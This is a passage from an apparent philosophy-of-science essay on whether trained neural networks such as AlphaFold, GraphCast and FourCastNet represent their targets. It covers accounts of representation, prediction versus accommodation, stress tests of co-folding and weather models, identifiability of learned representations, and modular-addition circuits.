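GraphCast seems to meet both conditions easily, since forecasters use it to draw conclusions about the weather. But on this account, we learn little about its internal states by calling it a representation. Hudson (2024), reviewing Suárez's book *Inference and Representation*, thinks the account leaves out something important. Suárez says that equations for the numbers of predators and prey don't explain those numbers merely by fitting them, because the fit could be accidental. Hudson argues that ruling out an accident requires something in the world to correspond to the model, a requirement the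 inferential account was supposed to avoid.

### Kieval on generic and theory-based networks

Kieval's case against generic networks, which are designed with hardly any theory of the target, starts from demanding accounts of representation. On these accounts, a model represents its target through an objective relation such as similarity or shared structure, and scientists use this relation by agreeing which parts of the model stand for what. If a simple statistical model adds half a unit of blood pressure for each year of age, everyone knows that the half stands for the yearly rise in blood pressure. Scientists have no such agreement about the weights in a generic network, and they don't need one to use its output.

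Researchers can use probes and interventions to try to interpret a trained network. Kieval thinks this mostly explains the network rather than the target. For example, a researcher might show that a weather network depends on an internal state that tracks humidity, but be unable to use that state to reason about the weather.

Modest accounts drop the objective relation and require only that scientists can justify the conclusions they draw. Khalifa, Millson and Risjord (2022) developed one such account in *Scientific Representation*. It has five requirements, including that no known facts undermine the conclusion. Kieval assesses how generic networks do on the other four.

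| Requirement | What scientists have to do | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation | Derive the conclusion from the model | Yes, by running the network |
| Relevance | Show that the model can answer the question | Yes, through choices about design and data |
| Measurement | Justify how they measure things and set values | Yes, through choices of samples and inputs |
| Characterisation | Interpret the model's parts using what they know of the target | No |

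Suárez could avoid this problem by allowing any use of one thing to draw conclusions about another. A network would then represent its target simply because people run it and believe the result, which is the triviality that worries Kieval. By the same standard, the harbour master's replayed record would represent the sea just as well as Kelvin's machine does.

His solution depends on how people design the network. A generic network can learn almost any function, including many that rely on accidents in the data. Designers who know something about the target can build in restrictions that rule out some of these functions or make them harder to learn. If the restrictions suit the target and the trained network predicts well, it is more likely to have found real structure. Its designers then have a defeasible warrant (a reason for belief that later evidence could overturn), even if they can't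 interpret the network's internal states.

Kieval's example is the geometry that AlphaFold 2's designers built into it. A generic network could easily estimate three distances that no triangle could have, but AlphaFold 2's design discourages this. That gives us some reason to expect its internal states to track possible shapes, even before examining them.

The example supports Kieval less than it may seem to. The rule holds for any three points, not just those in a protein, so the example gives no reason to think that the network represents the forces that fold a protein. In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) also warn that predictive models are not designed to discover mechanisms, even when they have built-in knowledge of a field.

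Kieval concludes only that generic networks offer a weaker warrant, not that they offer none. Experiments on planetary orbits give some support to his emphasis on design, since changing the architecture changed what the networks learned.

### Duede on networks as idealised models

Duede thinks that even generic networks represent their targets. Scientists take a network's input and output numbers to stand for particular features of the target, and he considers this enough to make the whole network a representation. He then asks how detailed that representation is.

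In a simple statistical model, nearly every variable stands for something in the target. The lattice gas, a model of fluids, is at the other extreme. Everything in it happens at points on a flat grid, and time advances in steps. Physicists have used it to predict large-scale patterns of flow, but that success doesn't show that water moves on a grid. Duede calls models like this highly idealised, because we can't match most of their parts to parts of the target. He puts trained networks in the same category.

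Comparing a network to a lattice gas is useful, but physicists know how a lattice gas distorts a fluid because they chose the distortions. Nobody chose most of a network's distortions, so it is harder to tell which conclusions drawn from the network are safe.

Duede insists that anyone who sees more detail in a network needs an independent reason to do so. In 2018, Jha and colleagues trained a network to predict the heat released or absorbed when a material forms from its elements, using only the elements in the material as input. They found that the first layer grouped elements much as the periodic table does, while later layers seemed to respond to interactions between elements. They concluded that the network had learned essential chemistry by building complex features from simpler ones.

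Duede replies that they assumed from the start that the layers contained such features. A later layer transforms the numbers from an earlier one, but combining numbers isn't the same as combining concepts. He also rejects the argument that networks must represent things in detail because brains do, comparing it to saying that aeroplanes can fly because birds also have wings.

He is right to ask for an independent reason, but the periodic table may partly provide one. Chemists established it without the network, and the network didn't have it among its inputs, so the match is some evidence that the first layer reflects real similarities between elements. The match doesn't support the more ambitious claim about the later layers, or show that the predictions depend on the grouping.

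Duede also has less confidence than Sullivan in saliency maps. A map that highlights an eagle's beak and eyes may not show that the network recognises eagles by these parts, because inactive units may matter just as much as active ones, and networks often rely on statistical shortcuts that are hard to detect. If he is right, it will often be difficult to find out which features need a link to the target.

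### Whether built-in theory is evidence for the theory

Kieval uses a theory we already trust as a reason to trust a network. Using that same network as evidence for the theory would then be circular without some further test.

Suppose we build a network to predict a pendulum's motion and design it so that the total energy in its predictions never changes. It will conserve energy whatever data we train it on, so we learn nothing about pendulums from seeing it do so. But we can learn something from whether its predictions are accurate. If the pendulum swings 10 degrees to each side at first but only 5 degrees after ten minutes, the network will be wrong, because it can't represent the energy lost to friction. If its predictions are right, we have learned that the pendulum loses hardly any energy in that time.

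Even then, the assumption might have helped only because any restriction leaves a network less room to fit noise. We could check this by training two more networks, one with no restriction and one with an equally strict restriction that has no basis in physics. If the network that conserves energy does better than both, this is some evidence that the assumption suits the pendulum. If the arbitrary restriction helps just as much, the improvement is not evidence for conservation of energy.

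In *From Inverse Problems to Neural Operators*, Rowan (2026) assumes that physical systems obey differential equations with only a few, fairly simple terms. Rowan uses this assumption about the world to argue that only some kinds of model can discover mechanisms and so predict well in new situations. One method Rowan discusses searches for an equation by combining a few terms from a list the user supplies. If the true law contains a term that isn't on the list, the method can't find that law, but it may still return a short equation that fits quite well. A short result therefore isn't good evidence that nature is simple.

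Rowan defends the assumption by pointing to the many simple equations that physicists already use. This is independent evidence, though Rowan admits that scientists may prefer simple equations partly because they are easier to work with.

A theory can seem well established and still be wrong. Ptolemy built circular motion around a stationary Earth into his model because it fitted the best physics of his time. By Kieval's standard, ancient astronomers were probably warranted in taking the model seriously, but later evidence overturned it.

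### Generic networks that succeed without a theory

If Termine and colleagues are right that people can build a network without any theory of its field, some networks may succeed in fields where nobody has a good theory. They add that scientists do need a theory of the field to use the network in their research.

ESM-2 is a language model for proteins, with much the same design as language models for text. Posner and colleagues report that researchers have found internal features in it that match common structural patterns and known binding sites, where other molecules attach to a protein. Geneformer and scGPT also use this general design, but they were trained on records of which genes are active in single cells. Researchers found patterns in these models that reflect which genes are active together, not which genes control which.

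This difference matters when somebody intervenes. Two genes may be active together because a third gene switches both on. Switching off one of the two would then not affect the other. Posner and colleagues cite a study in which models of this kind did no better than simpler methods at predicting the effects of such changes.

The design alone can't explain why the protein model did better, since all three networks have similar designs. Researchers found the match in ESM-2 by comparing its features with what biologists already knew, and they didn't need a theory-based design to do so. This supports Sullivan's general approach more than Kieval's emphasis on architecture, because the evidence for a link can come after training.

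When nobody has suitable concepts to compare the features with, as in Boge's Actually Smart Hans Problem, scientists can still experiment on the target. For Deep Patient, Sullivan suggests clinical trials and studies that follow patients over many years. Researchers can run these without a full theory of the disease, as long as they can turn what the network has found into a hypothesis about something they can measure or change.

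A defender of the no-miracles argument might say that this is the same kind of evidence, obtained from a more demanding test. If biologists switch off a gene and a network correctly predicts what happens, that is another predictive success. Sullivan could accept this and still deny that accuracy on the original medical records would have been enough. The disagreement would then be mostly about how different the new conditions have to be.

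## Does success on new cases show more than a good fit?

Philosophers disagreed about the value of success on new cases long before neural networks existed. A theory accommodates evidence if it was designed to fit that evidence, and predicts it otherwise. In the 1840s William Whewell argued that predicted evidence supports a theory more strongly than accommodated evidence does. John Stuart Mill replied that a fact gives a theory the same support whether people learned it before or after proposing the theory.

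A simple example helps explain why many people side with Whewell. Suppose a researcher fits a curve with five adjustable numbers to five measurements. Such a curve can be made to pass through almost any five points, so the fit is no evidence that the curve describes the process behind them. A sixth measurement could fall far from the curve, so it is evidence if it lands nearby. If it would land near the curve 90% of the time when the curve is right and 5% when it is wrong, then landing there multiplies the odds that the curve is right by 18.

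Imre Lakatos thought that evidence is novel if nobody knew it when the theory was constructed. In 1973 Elie Zahar argued that evidence is novel if the theory's author did not use it to build the theory. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. On Zahar's view general relativity still predicted this, because Einstein did not build the theory around it. In 2003 Roger White gave similar definitions and compared theorising to taking a theory off a library shelf. Pizzochero and Ratti think this comparison describes training well. The network's design determines which sets of weights are on the shelf, and training selects one. On their version of White's definition, a correct output is a prediction only if training did not select the network for giving that output for that input.

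### From one hospital to another

Pizzochero and Ratti trained a network to recognise breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. The training images were small patches of stained tissue from one Dutch hospital, labelled by pathologists. They then tested the network on new slides from the same hospital and on 34,904 patches from a second hospital that prepares and stains its slides differently. They measured the AUC, the chance that the network scores a random cancerous patch higher than a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC averaged 0.98 at the first hospital and 0.94 at the second over five training runs.

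The network had seen none of these images, but Pizzochero and Ratti don't count all its correct answers as predictions, because they think training selects a network for patterns and not for individual images. They count correct answers on new slides from the first hospital as pure accommodations, because those slides contain the same patterns as the training slides. Slides from the second hospital share the patterns of cancer but not those of the stain, so correct answers there are a mixture of accommodation and prediction. A pure prediction would need an image that shares no patterns with the training data, and the network could classify such an image correctly only by luck.

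If this argument is right, every scientific prediction seems to be an accommodation. Einstein's prediction that the Sun bends starlight also relied on patterns of gravity present in older data. Pizzochero and Ratti answer that Einstein was constrained by principles that did not come from those data, such as the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, whereas the constraints on a network are generic. This answer is fair for their cancer network but less fair for AlphaFold 2, because its designers built geometry into it. By Pizzochero and Ratti's standard, some of AlphaFold 2's successes should therefore be closer to prediction.

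To place an answer between the two extremes, they define a prediction score. Just before its final step, the network turns each image into a list of 512 numbers, which they rescale so that the squares add up to 1. They then find the k training images whose lists are closest to that of the new image:

S = (average distance to those k training images) / √2

None of the numbers is negative, so two lists can be at most √2 apart, and S lies between 0 and 1. For example, if each list had two numbers instead of 512, an image at (0.8, 0.6) whose nearest neighbour is at (1, 0) would be √(0.2² + 0.6²), or about 0.63, away from it. Its score for k = 1 would be about 0.45. Pizzochero and Ratti read a low score as a sign of accommodation.

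With k = 10, the median score at the second hospital was 0.11 for correct answers and 0.19 for wrong ones. Nine in ten correct answers scored below 0.21. The network was less confident in correct answers with higher scores (rank correlation −0.85). Pizzochero and Ratti conclude that the network's successes are mostly accommodations, and that it tends to fail on cases where a correct answer would have come closest to a prediction.

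They repeated the measurement on ESM-2, a protein language model whose training data date from 2021 or earlier. They took 300 proteins that a curated database added in 2026, hid 15% of the amino acids in each and had the model fill them in. It got 5,583 right. The median score of these answers, measured against a sample of 10,000 older sequences, was 0.17 for k = 10, again near the low end.

### Capturing a pattern also lowers the score

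The score is hard to interpret because it is a distance inside the network. A perfect detector might turn every image of cancer into the list (1, 0) and every healthy image into (0, 1), whatever the stain, scanner or hospital. Each new image would then have the same list as some training image, so every score would be 0. Every success would count as pure accommodation, even though the detector had captured the difference between cancerous and healthy tissue as fully as any network could. A network that relied on some accidental feature common to both hospitals would also score close to 0, so we can't tell from a low score whether a network has captured the real difference or only fitted the data.

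Pizzochero and Ratti's own figures point to this problem. With k = 1,000, the median score of correct answers was 0.18 at the first hospital and 0.19 at the second. They take the similarity as further support for their view. But they also hold that the correct answers at the first hospital are all accommodations and those at the second are a mixture, and the score barely separates the two groups. It seems at least as likely that the network had become insensitive to most of the difference in staining. They had encouraged this by randomly varying the brightness and colour of the training images.

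The wrong answers have higher scores partly because of how the training images are arranged inside the network. They form two arcs, one for each class. An image that lands in the gap between the arcs is far from the training images and also near the boundary between the classes, where we would expect errors and low confidence anyway.

Another weakness of the protein test is that Pizzochero and Ratti compute the score from an average over the whole protein, so every hidden amino acid in it gets the same score, however hard it was to guess. They also acknowledge that most proteins new to the database are related to old ones.

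It would also help to measure how much images differ without using the network, for example by comparing the dyes and tissue preparation. If two images differ greatly by that measure but the network places them close together and labels both correctly, it has probably captured something they share. If we used only the internal score, we would count this against the network.

### A dilemma for the no-miracles argument

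Pizzochero and Ratti use their account to pose a dilemma for anyone who infers a network's accuracy from its success. If success means novel prediction in the strict sense, even accurate networks almost never succeed, so the argument has a false premise. If success includes correct answers under changed conditions, most successes are accommodations. Training selected the network for the patterns involved, so its success is not a miracle that needs explaining.

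A realist can reject the strict sense, because a pure prediction, as defined here, could come true only by luck, and realists don't need successes of that kind. The other half of the dilemma is more serious, but the reply drawn from Kelvin's machine and the replayed record also applies to it. Training would also have favoured a network that recognised cancer by the exact shade of the first hospital's stain, so training doesn't explain why this network still works at the second hospital.

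The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Pizzochero and Ratti accept that success after a shift can strongly confirm a network. They also think a network can offer something new without making pure predictions, especially by connecting inputs and outputs that no existing theory connects. They take no position on whether the patterns that survive a shift are causes. At the second hospital, only the preparation of the slides was different. Researchers in other fields have tested more demanding changes.

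### Altered binding sites

Co-folding models, of which AlphaFold 3 is the best known, predict the combined shape of a protein and a small molecule attached to it. When the user supplies the binding site, AlphaFold 3 places the molecule within 2 ångströms of its measured position more than 93% of the time, compared with about 60% for conventional physics-based docking software. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) asked whether this accuracy depends on the forces that hold the molecule in place.

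Masters and colleagues started with CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP has a strong negative charge, and positively charged amino acids in the binding pocket help hold it. They changed the 11 amino acids that touch ATP and ran four co-folding models on the altered protein. They also ran physics simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay bound.

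| New amino acids in the pocket | ATP bound in the simulation | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| None (original protein) | 61% | ATP in the pocket |
| Glycine, which has almost no side chain | 42% | ATP in the pocket, in much the same position |
| Phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket | 0% | Still biased towards the pocket; two models leave ATP entirely inside |
| Amino acids with dissimilar properties | 0% | ATP in the original pocket |

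The glycine result is weak evidence against the models, because ATP often stays bound in the simulation too. The other two results are much stronger evidence. Several predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. All four models had trained on CDK2 with ATP, but three of them made the same mistake with a protein and inhibitor that were not in their training data. Masters and colleagues then altered 285 complexes in the same three ways. With each change, AlphaFold 3 left the molecule in its original position in more than half of the cases it had predicted correctly before the change.

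The models did respond to some changes. When Masters and colleagues replaced ATP's negatively charged end with a positively charged one, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 eventually moved the molecule partly out of the pocket. In another test, they added methyl groups to glucose, which weakens its binding to the protein. Chai-1 moved the glucose out after the first methyl group, which Masters and colleagues count as the expected response. But in their own simulation, glucose stays bound 81% of the time with one methyl group and 6% with two, so Chai-1 may simply be sensitive to any change.

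The models' input makes the mistake more understandable. They receive an alignment of related proteins as well as the sequence itself, and a database search probably returns the same relatives after 11 changes, so most of the input still described an ordinary CDK2. But this also suggests that the models place molecules largely by family resemblance. On unaltered proteins, family resemblance and physical attraction usually lead to the same placement, so accuracy on these proteins can't show which one a model uses.

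Later work is mostly in line with this. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (2026) found that accuracy depends strongly on how similar a complex is to the training data. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) found that AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 both have limited accuracy when a mutation strongly disturbs a protein's shape.

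*What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026) gives a more mixed picture. It estimates the probability Boltz-2 assigns to each possible arrangement, including very rare ones. When one drug-like molecule was present with the protein p38α, Boltz-2 put it in the main pocket 99.97% of the time. When a second molecule occupied the main pocket, Boltz-2 put the first in another pocket 99.99% of the time, as in laboratory structures. The energy barrier for leaving that pocket was roughly similar in Boltz-2 and in a separate physics calculation. However, the training data contained close matches for these arrangements.

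Hasyim also tested chignolin, a tiny protein that is unfolded about 45% of the time in experiments. Boltz-2 gives it a 0.0025% chance of leaving its folded shape. The model predicts the folded shape correctly but greatly overestimates its stability, as we would expect if it had trained mainly on folded proteins.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather researchers can control the shift more precisely by choosing what to leave out of training. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues did this with FourCastNet, a weather model, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They removed every moment from 1979 to 2015 when the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed a quarter of the data, including nearly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. For comparison, they made a second training set of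 the same size that kept the strong storms. They trained five networks on each set and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, in which the pressure fell below 970 hectopascals.

The networks trained on strong storms forecast the 20 storms fairly well. The networks trained without strong storms predicted pressures that barely fell below 980 hPa. When Sun and colleagues started these networks from a storm already stronger than any in their training data, the networks predicted that it would weaken. Yet all the networks forecast ordinary global weather about equally well, so this failure did not show up in the usual scores.

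The reduced training data still contained storms outside the tropics with pressures as low as a Category 5 cyclone's. These storms didn't help the networks forecast strong tropical cyclones, probably because they get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get it from condensing moisture. But when Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from only one ocean, the networks could still forecast many of the strongest storms there. FourCastNet had therefore captured something about strong cyclones that carries over from one ocean to another, but it had not captured a rule that extends from weak cyclones to strong ones.

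They also checked a physical relation. Above the layer of air that the surface slows by friction, the forces on the air circling a cyclone nearly balance:

g · dZ/dr = V²/r + fV

Here g is gravity, Z is the height at which the air has a given pressure, r is the distance from the storm's centre, V is the wind speed, and f depends on latitude and the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push of the pressure, and the right side combines the centrifugal and Coriolis forces. The training data obey this balance, but FourCastNet's forecasts broke it within about 200 kilometres of the centre, even when the network had trained on strong storms and forecast their strength well. Its success with those storms therefore did not depend on reproducing the balance.

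Newer models do better on related tests. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, studied 178 cyclones. For about 90% of the 41 storms they compared from 2025, the best AI model predicted the track better than the leading physics-based system, although the strongest winds it predicted were still too weak. After correcting for such overall biases, they found that the model reproduced the way wind and pressure vary together. Training did not directly reward this relation, because it scored each quantity and place separately. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026) reports a model that predicts the track, strength and size of cyclones with an average advantage of a day or more over leading operational systems. However, neither test withheld strong cyclones from training.

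In April 2024 a storm over Dubai brought 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, nearly twice the highest amount there in the training data. GraphCast predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, argue that the model had learned from similar storms elsewhere. When they cut the rain in those storms to 30 millimetres and briefly retrained GraphCast on the altered data, its forecast for Dubai fell to just above 30. This shows that what GraphCast learns in one place affects its forecasts in another. The result is weaker evidence that the model can't extrapolate, because the altered data also taught it a false upper limit on rain.

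Sun and colleagues speculate that GraphCast may place the Dubai storm near these distant storms in its internal space. If so, the Dubai storm would get a low prediction score, even though forecasters in Dubai had never seen anything like it.

### Whether AI models fail on record-breaking weather

Tests on record-breaking weather have given conflicting results. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026) found that GraphCast and two other AI models underestimated records, and underestimated them more when the old record was broken by a wider margin. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, object that even an ideal forecast of the average would show this pattern. Suppose a day's temperature is equally likely to be 38 or 42 degrees. The single forecast that minimizes the expected squared error is 40, which is 2 degrees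 too low on every day that reaches 42.

Researchers tested four AI systems that produce a range of possible forecasts, and scored them on both missed records and false alarms. For forecasts two days ahead over land in 2022, the AI systems had 18 to 34% less error on heat records than the leading physics-based system, and 34 to 41% less on cold records. Their advantage shrank in forecasts further ahead, and the results for wind were mixed. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) also favours the AI systems.

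These results undermine the claim that AI models always fail beyond past records, but they don't establish that the models have captured the physics of extremes. For one system, about 99% of the improvement on heat came from cases where no record occurred. A local record may also resemble weather from other regions in the model's training data, as in Dubai. Good evidence is still scarce. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) reviewed 73 studies and found that only a handful explicitly examined record-breaking events.

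A more accurate model can even be less physically realistic. In the real atmosphere, tiny disturbances grow very quickly and eventually limit how far ahead anyone can forecast. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of the AI model Pangu-Weather that advance the weather by different amounts of time at each step. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days but did not reproduce the rapid growth of tiny disturbances. The version with one-hour steps behaved more like a physics-based model, but its forecasts were useful for only 2 days.

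Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast processes. A network can learn the average effect of those processes on large weather patterns without reproducing them, and so avoid the errors they cause. Such a network may still mirror the large-scale weather, much as a map that lumps states together can preserve structure. But we can't conclude from its better forecasts that it mirrors the atmosphere in more detail.

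### Which successes separate the four positions

Correct answers on new cases from the same source are compatible with all four positions. A network would give them whether it relied on the first hospital's stain or had captured the structure of the tissue.

Success after a shift is more useful evidence if the shift breaks a correlation that the network might have relied on. The cancer network's success on the second hospital's images is evidence against the view that it fitted only the peculiarities of the first hospital's slides. This success isn't evidence against van Fraassen's view, because he already thinks that successful theories capture actual regularities. It also doesn't support one kind of realism over another, because it doesn't show which features of the tissue the network relies on.

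Structural realists need to know which relation a model has captured, so they need tests in which different relations lead to different answers. With the altered binding sites, for example, a model that relied on family resemblance would keep ATP in the pocket, while one that relied on physical forces would place it outside. A model that passed many such tests would give structural realists a much better case than one that was only accurate on natural proteins. It would also partly support Sullivan's view, since Masters and colleagues could design the binding-site test only because chemists already knew which forces matter in the pocket.

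None of these tests could force a constructive empiricist to become a realist, because they check only what instruments show.

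## Can equally successful models contain different mathematics?

Stanford worried that our best theories have rivals nobody has thought of, which fit the evidence just as well. With neural networks, we can ask how much the internal states of two rivals can differ if both give the same outputs. A model's inner variables are identifiable if its input-output behaviour determines them, apart from a stated class of harmless changes.

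### Changes that leave every output the same

Many networks, including most language models, have the same last step. The network turns the input x into a list of numbers, f(x), and has another list, g(y), for each possible answer y. It scores each answer with the dot product f(x)·g(y), which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Each answer gets a probability proportional to e to the power of its score.

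Suppose f(x) is (1, 2) and g(y) is (3, 1), so the score is 3 + 2 = 5. We then double the first number in every input's list and halve the second, and do the reverse to every answer's list. The lists become (2, 1) and (1.5, 2), and the score is still 3 + 2 = 5. In matrix terms, we have multiplied f by A, the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 0.5, and g by the inverse transpose of A. Any other invertible matrix would work, including one that rotates or skews the lists, because the two changes cancel in the dot product.

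This change alters some facts about the internal states, such as which are close together. Suppose three inputs have the lists (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). The first input is closer to the second than to the third. After the change, the lists are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 0.75), and the first input is closer to the third. The outputs therefore don't determine which inputs are close together inside the network. This is another reason to be cautious about Pizzochero and Ratti's prediction score, which they compute from such distances.

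But anything that can be calculated as a weighted sum of the original network's numbers can still be calculated that way after the change. If three times the first number plus the second gives the temperature in the original network, then 1.5 times the first plus twice the second gives it in the changed one. So a simple probe, of the kind Li and colleagues require, will succeed on both networks or fail on both.

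### When equal outputs fix the internal states

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that a single invertible matrix A turns one network's list of numbers into another's for every input if two conditions hold. The two networks must give exactly the same probability to every answer for every input, and their lists for the answers must be varied enough.

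The proof uses the ratio between the probabilities of two answers, whose logarithm is the difference between their scores:

log [p(y₁|x) / p(y₂|x)] = (g(y₁) − g(y₂))·f(x)

Suppose the lists have two numbers and there are three answers. In the first network, g(y₁) − g(y₂) is (1, 0) and g(y₁) − g(y₃) is (0, 1), so the two log-ratios are the two numbers in f(x), a and b. In the second network, the same differences are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Since the two networks give the same probabilities, the second network's numbers, a′ and b′, must satisfy a′ + b′ = a and a′ − b′ = b. So a′ is (a + b)/2 and b′ is (a − b)/2 for every input.

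If each list has M numbers, we need M independent equations like these, and therefore at least M + 1 possible answers. The language model GPT-2 has more than enough, with about 50,000 possible tokens and lists of roughly a thousand numbers. Pizzochero and Ratti's cancer network has too few, with only two possible answers for lists of 512 numbers. If its last step is the usual weighted sum, its outputs determine only one combination of those numbers.

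The theorem covers only the last list before the scoring, and nobody has a comparable result for the earlier layers. It also compares networks only with each other, not with the world. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) points this out and tries to relate learned states to the variables that generated the data. Two networks' states could match because both captured the target or the same quirk of the training data.

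### Nearly equal outputs are not enough

Separately trained networks never give exactly the same probabilities. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that two networks can give nearly the same probabilities even though no matrix comes close to turning one's internal states into the other's. They measured the difference between outputs by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. When there are at least M + 1 answers, such pairs of networks exist however small we want the divergence to be.

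For example, suppose six answers are spaced evenly around a circle. Their lists all have length ρ, and each input's list has length 1 and points at the right answer. To make the second network, we shuffle the answers around the circle and move the inputs along with them. The right answer still gets the highest score, but it has different neighbours. In both networks its score is ρ/2 higher than each neighbour's, so it is e^(ρ/2) times as likely. That is about 4.5 times when ρ is 3 and about 8,100 times when ρ is 18. The networks differ only in the probabilities they give to the wrong answers, which adds little to the divergence when all the wrong answers are very unlikely.

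Nielsen and colleagues simulated a pair of networks built on this principle. A similarity of 1 in the table would mean that a matrix turns one network's states into the other's.

| Length of the answers' lists (ρ) | Divergence between outputs | Similarity of internal states |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

They also found something like this in trained networks. They repeatedly trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, limiting it to two numbers per image so that they could plot the results. In one network the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a similarity of only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem because the networks' outputs weren't really close, with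 a divergence of about 1.1. Two numbers are also very few for ten classes, so each class has to lie next to others even if they have little in common.

Nielsen and colleagues then defined a stricter measure of the difference between outputs, which compares the logarithms of the probabilities, so the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million is large. They proved that networks that are close enough by this measure must have similar internal states. The guarantee applies only when the difference is below 1/(2M), or 0.0005 for lists of a thousand numbers. In their experiments on artificial data, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure and had more similar states.

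So the shuffled networks aren't perfect rivals in Stanford's sense. Their predictions differ, but only for outcomes to which both assign very low probability, so comparing only their top predictions would never reveal the difference. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) gives some reason to think that such extreme cases are uncommon in practice. It introduces definitions of identifiability that tolerate small errors, and reports that ordinary pretrained networks come close to meeting them. Independent component analysis, a method for finding directions in which the numbers vary independently, then removed much of the remaining ambiguity.

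### Adding on a clock face

Networks that learn to add hours on a clock, where 8 + 6 = 2, are a small case that researchers understand in unusual detail. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two methods that such networks learn.

Both methods begin by placing each number on a circle. On a 12-hour clock an hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The clock method adds the angles. The total is 420°, which is one full turn and another 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network works with the cosine and sine of each angle instead of the angle itself, so it needs the formulas

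cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v

sin(u + v) = sin u cos v + cos u sin v

For 8 and 6, these give (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5 and (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87, which are the coordinates of 2 o'clock. The network then scores each possible answer by taking the dot product of this point and the answer's point on the circle. The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others.

The pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points instead. For 8 and 6, the midpoint lies at 210° from the centre. The sum 1 + 1 is also 2, and its midpoint lies directly opposite, at 30°. All pairs that add up to 2 have midpoints on the same line through the centre. Every other answer has its own line, like the cuts in a pizza, so the network only needs to find which line the midpoint is on. It can score an answer by how far from the centre the midpoint lies along that answer's line,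 in either direction.

| Sum | Clock score for "2" | Pizza score for "2" |
|---|---|---|
| 7 + 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 1 | 0 |

The pizza score falls as the two numbers get further apart on the circle. For 10 and 4, which are opposite each other, the midpoint is the centre of the circle, where all the lines cross, so the method gives no answer. Networks often make up for this by running several copies of the method in parallel. In each copy the numbers go round the circle in steps of a different size, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another. Researchers have used a clock with 59 hours, where this works because no two hours are exactly opposite.

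Whether a network learns the clock or the pizza method depends on its width and on the strength of its attention heads. As these vary, the switch between the methods is sharp.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, although they seem to use different mathematics. The exact theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and by 4 is 2. The exact theorem can't break 59 into smaller divisors in this way because 59 is prime, but groups of units can do something similar. One group in the pizza network responds to numbers about 3.93 apart (59 divided by 15), which narrows the answer down to roughly every fourth number. Other groups use other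 spacings, and together they single out one answer. The units in the clock network work in the same way.

Both descriptions can be right, because one is more detailed than the other. The two networks combine their inputs differently but narrow down the answer in the same way. Both also place the numbers on circles, where moving on by an hour corresponds to a fixed rotation. This mapping preserves the clock's structure, so a structural realist could say that the networks have the important structure in common. We could still tell them apart without looking inside them, since the pizza network should be less confident about numbers that are nearly opposite on its circles.

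Correct answers alone don't show that a network contains circles, because a table of all 59 × 59 = 3,481 sums would be just as accurate.

### Why lookup tables soon become too big

Most tasks have far too many cases to list in a table. *The physics of representation* (Poldrack, 2020) gives the example of a grey photograph of the author's cat in a hat, which has about 1.5 million pixels. Each pixel can be any of 256 shades, so two pixels have 65,536 possible combinations. The whole photograph has 256 to the power of 1.5 million, a number with about 3.7 million digits. Computer scientists call this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality.

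The image-recognition networks Poldrack discusses have only tens of millions of weights, so they can't have memorised an answer for every image. He concludes that any system that behaves intelligently must contain internal states that reflect the structure of the world. For example, a network can still recognise a cat after the picture shifts by three pixels because its design treats small patches alike wherever they are. This design suits a world in which moving an object doesn't change what it is.

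This is a strong argument against tables, but it doesn't establish how closely a network has to match its target. A network that recognises wolves by the snow behind them doesn't need a table of all possible photographs either. Its inductive bias fits the world well enough to work on most photographs, yet it has learned little about wolves. Poldrack himself discusses networks that correctly label a picture of a panda, then label it a gibbon after a change too small for people to see.

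### The good regulator theorem

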